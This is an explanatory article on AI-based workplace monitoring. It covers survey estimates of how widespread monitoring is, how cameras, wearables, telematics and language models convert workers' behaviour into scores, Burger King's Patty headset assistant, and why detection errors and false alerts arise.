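# Monitoring Workers with AI, Cameras and Sensors: Privacy, Autonomy, Ethical Design and the Law

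## What is AI monitoring at work, and how common is it?

AI monitoring at work means using cameras, sensors or software to record what workers do, and artificial intelligence to turn the records into alerts, scores or decisions. Examples include a camera in a delivery van that watches the driver's hands, a program that listens to a cashier's conversations with customers, and one that ranks office staff by their laptop activity. Employers kept track of workers long before these tools existed, and the most common forms of monitoring today are still fairly simple, such as digital timesheets and door swipe cards. AI can interpret film, speech and text that a supervisor would otherwise have to watch, hear or read.

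Some disagreements about how common monitoring is arise because people define the term differently. In its broad sense, monitoring is any systematic recording of workers' behaviour, location, communications or bodies. Surveillance is monitoring that an employer uses to control or judge people. Not everyone separates the two. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) argue in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that collecting data counts as monitoring only if someone then uses the data to influence the worker, so monitoring always involves an exercise of power.

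Academic researchers mostly write about electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to observe, record and analyse information about job performance. Algorithmic management is software that assigns, directs or evaluates work, or disciplines workers, usually based on monitoring data. In the United States, Hertel-Fernandez (2024) prefers "automated management and surveillance" in *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*. Journalists like "bossware". According to The Star's *Are ‘bossware’ tools tracking you?* (2026), the word became popular through a 2020 report from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital privacy nonprofit.

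### Four stages, from sensor to consequence

Any monitoring system can be split into four stages: sensing, inference, decision and consequence. In a van, for example, a camera films the driver (sensing), and software labels a few seconds of film "phone in hand" (inference). A rule in the program, or a dispatcher who looks at the clip, then determines the response, which might be to sound a warning in the cab, file the event or take points off the driver's weekly score (decision). The driver might then hear a beep, have an awkward talk with a manager, get a smaller bonus or even lose the job (consequence).

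Each stage can go wrong on its own. The camera may work while the software mistakes a wallet for a phone, or the software may correctly detect a phone but the penalty may still be unfair because the van was parked. People can also object to one stage and not another. A driver may welcome the beep but resent the score, while a colleague may object to being filmed at all, however the footage is used. Humans may be involved at any stage or none.

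### From the stopwatch to the algorithm

Monitoring workers is as old as organised work, but *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, links its growth to industrialisation. In the late eighteenth century, many Americans made shoes, lace and cloth at home for piece rates and set their own pace. Factories put workers under one roof, where an overseer could see them. Historians disagree about whether factories were created for that purpose or because machines needed a central source of power. Even in factories, overseers mostly enforced hours and counted output, and left workers to decide how to do the job.

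From the 1880s, the engineer Frederick W. Taylor studied work with a stopwatch so that managers could set the best method for each task and the time it should take. Employers adopted his ideas from the 1910s, in offices as well as factories. Some fitted typewriters with counters to tally keystrokes, and some posted every clerk's figures on a chart "to excite the emulation of others".

By the 1980s, office computers could count how much work clerks did. The Office of Technology Assessment defined electronic work monitoring as "the computerized collection, storage, analysis, and reporting of information about employees' productive activities". It estimated that employers used such statistics to evaluate 4 to 6 million US office workers, most of them in clerical or other repetitive jobs. *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021) traces the term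 researchers use today to that definition, and adds that early definitions focused mainly on call centres. Call centres are easy to monitor this way because the equipment that distributes calls also times them, so employers get the statistics at almost no extra cost. To check what workers said, however, a supervisor still had to listen in, as telephone companies' supervisors had been doing for more than 80 years.

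Kalischko and Riedl describe a progression from recording keystrokes to tracking emails and websites, then to small sensors around the workplace, and finally to algorithms that profile people and help decide whom to hire, promote or fire. During the 2020 pandemic, employers increased their monitoring of people who worked from home because managers could no longer see their staff. Privacy campaigners criticized Microsoft for a "productivity score" that let managers follow individuals' use of its office programs. Microsoft scaled the feature back, but employers kept monitoring workers after the lockdowns. In August 2026 thousands of employers were using digital tools to track where workers were, log how fast they finished tasks and access the cameras on work laptops and phones, according to ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026).

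### What AI changes

A supervisor can listen to only so many calls in a day, so most of what workers said went unheard. Software doesn't have this limit. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reports that in 2026 Burger King announced Patty, a chatbot that runs in employees' headsets and tracks whether cashiers leave out "please" and "thank you". To do the same job with people, a restaurant would need someone standing beside every till.

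Monitoring has also become cheaper. Taylor's methods required experts with clipboards. Michele Molè, a researcher in employment law at the University of Groningen, says that an employer of any size can now add a monitoring app, and compares doing so to downloading Spotify.

AI software also infers things that cameras and microphones can't measure directly, such as friendliness, tiredness or disloyalty. It does this from a worker's voice, face or pattern of messages, and it can be wrong. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that employers can now build "dossiers" to punish workers or try to predict what they will do.

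Monitoring can affect workers without any manager acting. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that software automatically allocates the working time of 24% of EU workers. For a smaller share, it assesses performance and attaches rewards or penalties to the result. Firms leave this analysis to algorithms because sensors produce more data than any manager could read.

Most of the systems now in European workplaces assist human managers rather than replace them, according to *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament by De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025). Many contain no AI. For example, a fixed rule that docks pay when a worker swipes a card late automates a penalty, but employers could have written that rule decades ago.

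### Why employers monitor, and what they do with the results

Employers usually give one or more of five reasons for monitoring workers: output, safety, security, legal compliance and training. Kalischko and Riedl read the research as showing that output is the main one. Managers told the Office of Technology Assessment that monitoring helped them raise productivity, keep up standards, spot bottlenecks and plan how many people and machines they would need. The van camera is a safety measure. Security covers theft, fraud and the misuse of equipment. For instance, a US government audit in the 1980s found that about a third of federal employees' long-distance calls to outside numbers were personal.

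Legal compliance is a less obvious reason to monitor workers. Regulation may drive the use of monitoring software in finance and transport, according to *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a study by Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions. An employer that has to limit working hours, for example, needs some record of them. Monitoring can also help with training, since a recorded call can show a new employee exactly where a conversation went wrong.

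Some workers share these aims. Employees told the Office of Technology Assessment that monitoring was useful because it gave them better control of their own work and made their supervisors judge them on objective grounds. Employers also argued that a record of a call protects everyone in a later dispute. But Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University who has reviewed the research, told Scientific American that many workplaces collect data simply because they have the technology, and end up with "terabytes of data on a drive somewhere".

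How the employer uses the results matters at least as much as the stated reason for monitoring. Monitoring is evaluative when the employer uses the results to judge, reward or punish the worker, and developmental when the worker receives them as feedback for learning. The van camera can be used for either. If it beeps and keeps no record, only the driver gets the feedback. If it sends the clip to a manager who sets bonuses, the monitoring is evaluative, even though the sensing and inference are the same.

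Lannie Duong, a pharmacist whose case ABC News describes, was subject to evaluative monitoring. Her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and asked in performance reviews why she took so long with each patient. Many of those patients had chronic illnesses, and she often needed an interpreter to talk to them. The same data might have helped her argue for longer appointments. Her employer could also have first collected it for harmless planning, since an employer can move from developmental to evaluative monitoring without changing the equipment. Using data for a purpose other than the original one is called function creep.

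### How common monitoring is

Estimates of algorithmic management in Europe run from about one firm in seven to four firms in five. The high figure comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) paper *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, which is based on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The survey covered 15 kinds of software, seven of them for monitoring. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues surveyed workers by telephone, while Eurofound conducted 36,644 face-to-face interviews with workers in 35 countries for its European Working Conditions Survey. De Micheli and colleagues compare the OECD and Eurofound surveys with a Eurobarometer opinion poll for the European Commission and with ESENER, a survey of workplaces by the EU's health and safety agency.

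| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2024 | Managers in the US, Japan, France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Firms with at least one software tool to monitor workers | US about 90%; the four European countries 67%; Japan 32% |
| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, 2024–25 | 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries | Workers who say their employer digitally monitors a given thing | Hours 37%; entry and exit 36%; cameras 14%; internet use 14%; calls or emails 12%; computer use 11% |
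| Eurofound, 2024 | Employees in the EU | Employees who say a computer program monitors their performance | 19% |
| Eurobarometer, 2024, in De Micheli and colleagues | Workers in the EU | Workers who report any algorithmic management at their workplace | 51.3% |
| ESENER, 2024, in De Micheli and colleagues | Workplaces in the EU | Firms that use algorithmic management | 14.5% |

Part of the gap comes from who answers the survey. A manager answers for the whole firm, and may say yes even if the tool covers only one department. Workers can report only the monitoring they know about, and only about half of those surveyed by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues said their employer had explicitly told them about its monitoring. Surveys of workers may therefore underestimate how common monitoring is.

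The wording of the survey questions probably matters more. In the same year, 16.5% of German firms in ESENER and 78% of German firms in the OECD survey reported some algorithmic management. Both were surveys of firms, so the difference cannot come from asking workers instead of managers. De Micheli and colleagues attribute it to the breadth of the OECD's question, and the OECD explains its high figures the same way. Its definition includes software that collects data about workers without processing them, so a firm with an electronic timesheet could count as using algorithmic management.

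Estimates from a single survey can differ widely depending on what is counted. In Eurofound's interviews, 19% of employees reported that a program monitors their performance. From the same interviews, De Micheli and colleagues conclude that some form of algorithmic management influences the work of 42.3% of workers. Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) also sets a low threshold, counting a program if it does the task to "either a large extent or some extent".

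The surveys disagree about which countries monitor workers most, as well as about how common monitoring is. Denmark ranks highest in Eurofound's survey, with 70.1% of workers, but falls below the EU average in Eurobarometer, with 47%.

The share of workers counted as monitored has long depended on what counts as monitoring. In the 1980s, an expert in the US health insurance industry told the Office of Technology Assessment that computers gathered statistics on about 80% of the industry's workers, but that employers used the statistics to measure individual performance for only about 20%.

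In the EU, more than a third of workers have an employer that digitally records their hours, and roughly one employee in five says that software monitors their performance. The share monitored by AI in the strict sense is probably smaller, though none of these surveys measured it. The tools most likely to need AI are among the rare ones. De Micheli and colleagues report that 6% of European firms use software to monitor the content or tone of conversations and emails and 5% to monitor fatigue or alertness, compared with 44% for working time. The interviews behind all these numbers took place in 2024 or early 2025, and the figures for AI are the most likely to have risen since.

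American firms appear to monitor workers a good deal more than European firms do. Over three-quarters of the US managers in the OECD survey said their firms had ten or more of the 15 kinds of software, while European firms typically had three to five. A 2022 New York Times investigation, cited by Scientific American, found that eight of the ten largest private US employers tracked individual workers' productivity, often in real time.

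A coalition of research and labour organisations published *Bossware Comes to California* through the UC Berkeley Labor Center in October 2026. It draws on the first-hand experience of 25 workers in industries from health care and warehousing to software and cleaning, according to Lansing (2026) in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*. Their accounts can show how these systems affect workers and that they have reached many industries, but cannot show what share of Californians work under them. Lansing's summary that bossware is "widespread across industries" is therefore true only in the sense that it is found in many industries.

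### Which workers employers watch most closely

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues distinguish physical monitoring, which tracks a worker's location by camera, sensor or vehicle tracker, from activity monitoring, which tracks what a person does on a computer or telephone. Physical monitoring is common in transport, mining and manufacturing. Activity monitoring occurs mainly in offices and is most common in finance and public administration. Working time is recorded nearly everywhere.

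Lorry drivers are the extreme case of physical monitoring. Six in ten said their employer tracked their vehicle, compared with fewer than one in ten workers overall, and about a third reported location sensors, compared with 4% overall. Bank tellers were more than twice as likely as other workers to have their computer use or their calls and emails monitored. Physical and digital monitoring are both common in gambling and betting, probably because workers have access to so much money. In that industry, 73% of workers reported cameras and 43% reported monitoring of their internet use, though the sample included only 128 of them. Gambling workers reported an average of 2.8 of the survey's ten forms of monitoring, tellers and lorry drivers 2.4, and all workers about 1.5.

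Eurofound found a similar pattern, with algorithmic management most common among clerical workers, technicians and machine operators and rare in education, farming and construction. Monitoring also varies by country. About half of workers in Romania, Malta and Bulgaria told Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues that cameras monitored them at work, compared with only 5% in Germany, Austria and Sweden. The researchers suspect that national laws and ways of organising work partly explain the difference.

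The evidence is mixed on whether monitoring falls mainly on people at the bottom of the labour market. De Micheli and colleagues found that in most EU countries the best-educated workers are the most likely to encounter algorithmic management. In California, by contrast, people with no more than a high school degree were around twice as likely as those with graduate degrees to have an employer that monitored the speed of their work, according to the California Labor Lab. The Inland Empire Labor and Community Center identifies transport and logistics workers as especially affected.

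The two findings may well be compatible, because they concern different things. The European figure includes an analyst whose software assigns her work, while the Californian one includes a warehouse worker whose scanner times every item and who is less free to slow down. In the European data, too, physical monitoring goes with night shifts, long hours and low pay, while activity monitoring goes with working from home on a regular schedule. The main figures from both Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues and Eurofound also leave out the self-employed, including many of the couriers and drivers who get their jobs, ratings and pay from an app.

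## How do cameras, sensors and software turn behaviour into a score?

A camera records light, and a scanner records a barcode and a time. Neither measures effort, care or friendliness. Software turns these recordings into a score in several steps, and at each step a developer or employer chooses a setting that can change the result.

### From a video frame to a labelled action

Video is a series of still images, or frames, each stored as a grid of coloured dots called pixels. Monitoring software rarely analyses every frame at full size, because that takes a lot of computing power. *Multi-Camera Worker Tracking in Logistics Warehouse Considering Wide-Angle Distortion* (2025) describes an experiment in which 19 cameras recorded 30 minutes of video at only five frames per second, which still produced 171,000 frames. Someone also has to choose the image size. If a system shrinks a frame from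 1,920 pixels across to 640, a hand that was 30 pixels wide becomes 10, and the software may no longer be able to tell what the hand is holding.

Next, a detection program finds the people and objects in each frame. Developers train it on images in which people have marked the things it should find, such as workers, helmets and forklifts. According to VentureBeat, makers of workplace safety systems take these images from cameras, the web and other sources. They may then adjust, or fine-tune, the program with a smaller set of images from the setting where it will run. The program draws a box around each thing it finds and gives the box a confidence value between 0 and 1. If the developer keeps only boxes above 0.8, the program will miss some people in dim corners, but with a limit of 0.3 it may count a coat on a hook as a worker.

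The software detects people in each frame separately, so a tracking program has to link the detections. It compares the positions and contents of the boxes from one frame to the next and gives each person a temporary number, such as worker 7. Following worker 7 from one camera to another is harder. The software has to work out where on the warehouse floor each camera sees the person, and wide-angle lenses bend the image, which makes those positions less accurate. In the 19-camera experiment the tracking results contained errors, and the researchers corrected the numbers by hand to create a reliable record for testing the software. An employer who runs such a system all day is unlikely to pay someone to make those corrections.

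The developer also chooses how long the software should wait for a worker to reappear after walking behind a shelf. The software records one worker as two if the wait is too short, and may give that worker's number to somebody else if it is too long.

Pose estimation then reduces each person to the positions of one or two dozen joints, usually including the shoulders, elbows, wrists and knees. From these positions the software can calculate angles, such as how far a worker is bending forward. *Privacy-Preserving Computer Vision for Industry* (2025) describes a system that combines several cameras' views into a three-dimensional skeleton and uses it to calculate an ergonomic risk score, an estimate of how much strain a posture puts on the body. Newer systems may not need the skeleton. *Vision-Language Models for Ergonomic Assessment of Manual Lifting Tasks* (2026) uses models that process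 both images and text to estimate, from ordinary video, how far from the body and how high a worker's hands are during a lift. Safety specialists use both distances to judge the strain on the back.

A single pose can't show whether someone is picking up a box or putting it down. An action classifier therefore takes a few seconds of poses or images and assigns a probability to each action on a list, such as 70% packing, 20% standing and 10% walking. The software usually keeps only the most likely label, so a 70% guess and a 99% guess look identical from then on. The classifier also can't choose an action that isn't on its list. If the list contains only packing, carrying, walking and standing, a worker reading a safety notice is labelled as standing.

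The last step is a rule that turns labels into an alert or a running total. Everguard, which developed a safety system for steelworks, told customers a few years ago that its cameras could spot a worker about to walk too close to a truck or its load. The system would warn both the worker and the truck's operator within seconds through a wearable device. Its competitor Intenseye sent safety managers alerts about 35 kinds of situation, such as missing protective equipment, and added up the results to give each site a compliance score. A false label stays in the running total, so it still affects the score after the brief annoyance of a false alert would have passed.

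### How an hour of video becomes a ranking

In this invented example, a camera above three packing benches in a warehouse films Ana, Ben and Chloe from ten to eleven o'clock. It records five frames per second, or 18,000 over the hour. Once a second, the software labels each packer "moving" or "still", depending on how far their wrists have moved. That makes 3,600 labels per person, and the software counts each run of "still" labels as one pause.

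Ana pauses 36 times, for 20 seconds each, while she waits for the next parcel on the conveyor belt, and once for three minutes to rest. Ben waits six times, for 90 seconds each, while a colleague fetches boxes for him. Chloe stands still once, for ten minutes, because she is on the phone to her supervisor about a damaged shipment.

The employer probably doesn't want to count every short pause as idleness, so it has to choose a minimum length. A worker's idle time is then the total length of all pauses at least that long.

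| Shortest pause that counts as idle | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Ranking, least idle first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 15 min | 9 min | 10 min | Ben, Chloe, Ana |
| 30 seconds | 3 min | 9 min | 10 min | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
| 2 minutes | 3 min | 0 min | 10 min | Ben, Ana, Chloe |

For the same hour of work, Ana ranks last with a ten-second minimum and first with a 30-second one, although she was the only person who took a rest. The camera records that someone is still but not why, so calling that person "idle" adds a judgement that isn't in the video.

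Suppose the employer chooses 30 seconds and reports the rest of the hour as active time, which is 95% for Ana, 85% for Ben and 83% for Chloe. If managers speak to everyone below 85%, they will speak to Chloe but not Ben because of a one-minute difference. Managers who see only the ranking won't know how small that difference was.

A tracking error can do more damage than a badly chosen setting. Suppose Ben and Chloe cross paths at 10:40 and the software swaps their numbers. Chloe's phone call, which she makes after the swap, goes on Ben's record, and two of Ben's waits in the last 20 minutes go on hers. Ben's record now shows 16 idle minutes and Chloe's shows three, the same as Ana's.

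The employer could improve the measure by leaving out pauses when the belt was empty, or by asking Chloe what she was doing. Both take extra work and require someone to suspect that the number is wrong, which is difficult for a manager who has only the ranking.

### Scanners, wearables, vehicles and computers

An employer can measure idle time without a camera. Handheld scanners log which item a worker scanned and when, and software can treat a long gap between scans as time away from work. But the worker may have been doing something useful during the gap, such as clearing up a spill. VentureBeat describes an Amazon system called "Time Off Task", which penalised warehouse employees for spending too much time away from assigned work such as scanning barcodes or sorting products into bins. Scientific American reports that Amazon also tracks many of its warehouse employees through badge swipes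 and workstation software.

An ordinary door badge records only when someone enters. A location badge sends a radio signal, and receivers around the building estimate the wearer's position from the signal's strength or timing. An employer can use a day of positions to infer how long someone spent in the break room and who stood next to whom, but not what they talked about.

Wearable devices measure the body. An accelerometer records changes in speed and direction many times a second, and software can recognise steps, lifts or falls from the pattern. *AdaptAI (2025)* describes a research system for office workers that counts steps to estimate how much they walk around the workplace. It also estimates stress, using a chest-worn heart sensor or a smartwatch.

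That estimate relies on heart-rate variability, which is how much the time between heartbeats varies. A common formula takes the differences between neighbouring gaps, squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root. If three gaps in a row last 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds, the result is about 55 milliseconds. For a steadier heart with gaps of 800, 805 and 795, it is about 8. Real systems use several minutes of heartbeats. Researchers associate low variability with stress, but age, illness and exercise also affect it, so the developer must choose whether to compare a worker with other people or with the same worker at rest.

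Employers track vehicles with telematics devices, which record where a vehicle is and how it moves. A GPS receiver records the vehicle's position every few seconds, which also gives its speed. An accelerometer detects hard braking and sharp turns, but it can't distinguish careless braking from braking to avoid a child. Cab cameras film the driver's face, and software processes the video in the same steps as the warehouse camera's. It finds the eyes and head, then infers drowsiness from how long the eyelids stay closed and distraction from where the head is pointing.

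A phone can replace much of this equipment. Many Domino's delivery drivers must now keep an app called Drivosity open on their own phones throughout the shift, according to *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026). The app uses GPS and AI to score each trip from 1 to 100. Managers reprimand drivers who fall below 85, and too many low scores can lock a driver out of the app, which in practice means losing the job. Employees complain that nobody has clearly explained how the app calculates scores. A driver who doesn't know whether a low score came from speed, braking or a poor GPS signal can't easily improve it or dispute it.

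Some fast-food employers also monitor what happens outside the car and in the restaurant. *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers' Every Move* (Waite, 2026) describes an app that measures how quickly workers walk to and from their cars. Wilkins reports that Yum Brands, which owns Taco Bell, KFC and Pizza Hut, has used a system designed to detect spills and inefficiency in the kitchen. Individual scores and rankings from such systems can influence schedules and discipline, according to QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026).

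A few employers record workers' brain signals. Electrodes in a headband pick up voltages of a few millionths of a volt from the scalp. Software separates the signal into slower and faster waves and infers drowsiness when certain slow waves become stronger. Scientific American reports that an Australian mining company has used such headbands to detect fatigue in miners. The headbands can't read thoughts, and they also pick up electrical activity from blinking and clenched jaws, which the software has to filter out.

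On an office computer, monitoring software can count keystrokes and mouse movements, log which program or website is open, and take pictures of the screen. The employer chooses how many minutes without a keystroke count as idle. Half an hour spent reading a printed contract produces no keystrokes, so it can count as idle time. Employers also often sort programs and websites into productive and unproductive ones, and a social media site may be classed as unproductive for an accountant but productive for someone in marketing.

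AI can now classify what a person is doing directly from images. AdaptAI prompts a model to describe the user's activity, such as browsing, coding or video conferencing, and to judge how critical the task is. The system uses that judgement to decide when to interrupt the user with a notification. An employer could use the same output to judge whether someone was doing important work, and an error would then harm the worker more than a badly timed notification.

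### How language models score speech

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can turn whole conversations into scores. For a phone call, speech recognition software first transcribes the conversation and separates the worker's words from the customer's. The simplest systems then search the transcript for phrases such as "thank you". A language model can instead apply a scoring guide written in ordinary language, such as "Did the employee understand the customer's problem? Answer from 1 to 5." The model returns a number, often with a short explanation, and other software averages the scores over a week or a month. Online chats are easier to score because they are already text.

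The scoring guide has the same role as the minimum pause in the warehouse. An employer who asks for warmth will rank the same calls differently from one who asks for a quick solution. Writing a new guide takes minutes and needs no engineer, so an employer can easily correct a bad measure or start measuring something new.

Errors in the transcript cause errors in the score. If speech recognition software transcribes a greeting wrongly because of a worker's regional accent, the worker may lose credit for it even though the customer heard it clearly. A transcript also leaves out tone of voice. Some systems measure pitch, loudness and speed separately and infer from them how friendly or annoyed a person sounds. This is a form of emotion recognition, and it rests on much weaker evidence than counting words.

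### What Burger King's assistant records, and who sees it

Burger King was testing its headset assistant, Patty, in 500 US restaurants when it announced the tool in February 2026. Patty listens for polite words, and the system can let managers know when employees say them, according to Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*. Patty can also tell employees how to make a menu item and warn the manager that the drink machine is low on Diet Coke. The company planned to offer the wider platform, BK Assistant, to all its US restaurants by the end of the year. It also planned to bring Patty to many of its 380 Canadian restaurants, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Burger King to bring AI-based voice coach to Canada later this year* (2026).

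The system starts recording when a customer pulls into the drive-through and stops when the interaction ends, according to Deseret News (2026). The company says it doesn't record every conversation between employees. Employees can also ask Patty questions, so the headset has to pick up at least those requests outside customer interactions. Burger King told Sherry that it analyses drive-through audio "to promote order accuracy and provide coaching insights" (*Burger King’s New AI Assistant Is Designed to Be Helpful*).

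Thibault Roux, Burger King's chief digital officer, told The Verge that the company had taught the system to recognise polite phrases, and that managers would be able to score their location's friendliness. Privacy Guides' *Burger King is Rolling Out AI in Employees’ Headsets* (2026) adds that the company also wants to capture the tone of conversations. Patrick Doyle, executive chairman of Burger King's parent company, called the tool "a game changer" when he presented it to investors, and asked, "Are they being friendly? Are they saying welcome?"

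A spokesperson was more cautious with Sherry and denied that Burger King had designed BK Assistant to check whether employees use particular words. The spokesperson said some test restaurants had "explored using aggregated keywords" to help managers understand service patterns. The company also told the Associated Press that the feature is "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts".

These accounts are mostly consistent if the software counts polite words for a whole restaurant and not for each person. eWeek's *Burger King’s New AI Assistant Guides Staff, Tracks Politeness* (2026) describes managers looking at combined figures and summaries for a location. In a company video, Patty tells a manager that "the team's friendliness scores were the highest this week". So Burger King may well be right that it doesn't score individuals. Its claim that the system isn't designed to track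 specific words is harder to believe, because a program can't count keywords without detecting them.

A team score can still expose one person. If one employee takes every drive-through order between 2 and 4 p.m., the restaurant's friendliness score for those two hours is that employee's score. How finely managers can break down the figures and whether the company keeps the audio matter more to a cashier than whether Burger King calls Patty a coaching tool. Burger King didn't mention the level of detail or audio storage in the statements that the Associated Press and Sherry quoted.

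### Joining the records, and where the software runs

BK Assistant combines drive-through audio with data from tills, kitchen equipment, stock systems and digital orders. Software joins records from different devices by matching something they share, usually an employee number, a time or a place. A till normally records who has logged in, so an employer could attach a name to a drive-through conversation by matching its time with the time of the order at the till, even if the headset had no named user. Nothing in Burger King's public descriptions shows that it does this.

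Movement can also identify people. *CorVS+ (2025)* describes a way to do this in warehouses by matching the paths that cameras record with data from sensors. If worker 7 on the video stops, turns and walks on at the same moments as the sensor that the employer issued to Chloe, then worker 7 is almost certainly Chloe. The cameras don't need to recognise her face, so a vendor can truthfully describe its video software as anonymous while the employer ends up with named records.

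More data can make a profile fairer. In the packing example, the phone system's log would show that Chloe was talking to her supervisor during her ten "idle" minutes. Her scanner log would show no scans in those minutes, but the same call caused that gap, so it isn't independent evidence against her. An employer who combines the camera and scanner data without the phone log will be more confident in the wrong conclusion.

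The employer must also choose how much each measure counts. Suppose Chloe packed 100% of her hourly target, Ben 87% and Ana 81%. If output and active time count equally, and the 30-second rule applies, Chloe scores 92, Ana 88 and Ben 86. Chloe was last on active time alone and now comes first. If active time counted for 80% of the score, Ana would be first again. No technical method can find the correct weights, because they depend on what the employer wants from its packers.

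Some of these steps run on a device at the workplace, and others on the vendor's servers. An alarm has to sound before a worker steps in front of a truck, so developers often put the detection software in the camera or on a computer in the building. Large language models need far more computing power than a headset has. Burger King says Patty uses "cloud-connected headsets" and an OpenAI model, which suggests that remote servers do at least part of the processing. The description doesn't specify whether the headsets send raw audio, a transcript or something else.

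Vendors also differ in what they keep. Intenseye told customers that it deleted camera footage immediately after processing it, and that its reports contained only anonymous, combined figures. Everguard's chief executive, Sandeep Pandya, told VentureBeat that customers generally wanted access to data for a month or more, in case they faced an insurance claim or had to reconstruct an accident. Those are sensible reasons to keep footage, but a company that keeps it can also recalculate last month's idle time with a new minimum pause, or search the footage for something nobody had in mind when the camera was installed.

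The employer may not know which of these things its vendor does. Molè, the Groningen employment law researcher, told Scientific American that bosses who download monitoring apps they can't customise in effect let outside companies take control of their employees' data. Some firms have decided against cameras altogether. *Privacy-Preserving Computer Vision for Industry* mentions a manufacturing software company that got promising results from monitoring production with cameras but gave the project up because of privacy concerns.

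## How often are the systems wrong about what a worker does or feels?

The error rate depends heavily on the task and the conditions. In recent tests, software detected fairly reliably when workers weren't wearing helmets, but the best of three programs correctly classified only 55% of clips of real driving. Claims about workers' feelings are even less well supported, because scientists disagree about whether a face reliably shows what a person feels.

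A monitoring system can mislead an employer in three ways. Misdetection means that the software reports something that didn't happen or misses something that did, as when it mistakes a coat on a hook for a worker. Invalid measurement means that the software measures something accurately, but the result doesn't show whether the work was good. A clinic can time a pharmacist's appointments to the second without learning whether her patients got the right advice. Lost context means that the system couldn't record a worker's good reason for what she did, as when a packer stands still for ten minutes because she is on the phone to her supervisor.

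Better cameras and software mainly reduce misdetection. Published accuracy figures mostly measure misdetection too, so a system with an excellent score can still lead to unfair decisions.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even a system with low error rates can produce mostly false alerts if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose software checks 10,000 video clips, 100 of which show a real safety violation. It catches 95% of the violations, which makes 95 true alerts. It also wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,900 clips, which makes 297 false alerts. Only 95 of the 392 alerts, or about one in four, are right.

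Engineers call the share of real violations that the software catches its recall, and the share of alerts that are right its precision. Here recall is 95% and precision is 24%. Precision falls further as violations become rarer, even though the software stays the same:

| Real violations in 10,000 clips | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 270 | 78% |
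| 100 | 95 | 297 | 24% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 300 | 3% |

So alerts will be least reliable at sites where workers nearly always follow the rules. With 100 real violations, cutting the false-alert rate from 3% to 0.3% would raise the share of correct alerts to about three in four.

Whether it is good enough for one in four flags to be correct depends on how the employer uses them. A safety officer who reviews 392 clips instead of 10,000 saves a lot of time, but an employer that deducts points automatically would impose three undeserved penalties for every deserved one. The chief executive of Intenseye, the safety software company, told VentureBeat that its system had detected over 1.8 million unsafe acts in 18 months, but nobody can interpret that number without knowing what share of the detections were correct. Customers worry about false alarms too. David Stickler, who ran Big River Steel,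 feared that too many unnecessary alerts could disrupt operations and make the plant less safe.

Small error rates also add up for one person. Suppose the software checks 200 clips of a worker each day, none of which shows a violation, and wrongly flags 0.1% of them. The worker then has about an 18% chance of at least one false alert each day (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) and a 63% chance over a five-day week. Over 20 working days, the worker would get four false alerts on average.

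This calculation assumes that errors occur at random, which they probably don't. If the software mistakes one worker's woollen hat for a bare head, it may do so every day, while her colleagues never get a false alert.

### Helmets, darkness and distance

Researchers often score detection software by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. A program scores well if it finds most of the real cases without many false alarms. The score isn't the percentage of workers the program judges correctly.

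Wang (2025), in *Automated non-PPE detection on construction sites using YOLOv10 and transformer architectures*, trained software to spot missing protective equipment, using footage from seven South Korean building sites and some public images. On new images from the same sources, the software scored 92.4 for missing helmets and 83.5 for missing safety shoes, which are harder to see. On four outside image collections, the helmet score fell to between 85.9 and 88.2. Two of those collections had also supplied some training images, and the software scored lowest on the other two.

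Poor light and overlapping workers each lowered the software's average score in Wang's test by only about two points. Object size mattered much more. The software scored 92 on large objects but 61 on those smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, so a worker's distance from the camera may matter more than the weather. Wang also chose site images that balanced workers with and without their equipment. On a real site where nearly everyone wears a helmet, a larger share of the alerts would be false.

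Darkness can reduce accuracy far more than Wang's result suggests. Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, found that software using an ordinary camera scored 39.7 for detecting objects in good light and 21.3 in low light. The low-light images were almost black, which probably explains most of the difference from Wang. They came from existing recordings made from a car on public roads, not from building sites. But when Feng and Zhou dimmed the floodlights on computer-generated building sites, the ordinary camera's score dropped to nearly zero. A sensor that records changes in brightness performed better.

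Some impressive results come from weak tests. In *Vision-enabled detection of safety helmet compliance in construction zones*, Do and Pham (2026) report a score of about 97 for their helmet detector and correct predictions in all 250 frames of a video. But their program counted a frame as correct if the detector found anything in it. The detector could have missed three helmets out of four and still scored 250 out of 250. They acknowledge low light, fog and partly hidden workers as limitations.

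Systems can also mistake one worker for another when workers are hidden from view. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Helmet Use Detection in Construction Sites via Fuzzy Logic-Based State Tracking*, designed a tracker for crowded sites where scaffolding and tools block the view. It still switched workers' identities five times in the test footage, while two competing systems did so ten and twelve times. Five switches is a good result for a site-wide safety count, but a single switch can put a violation on the wrong person's record.

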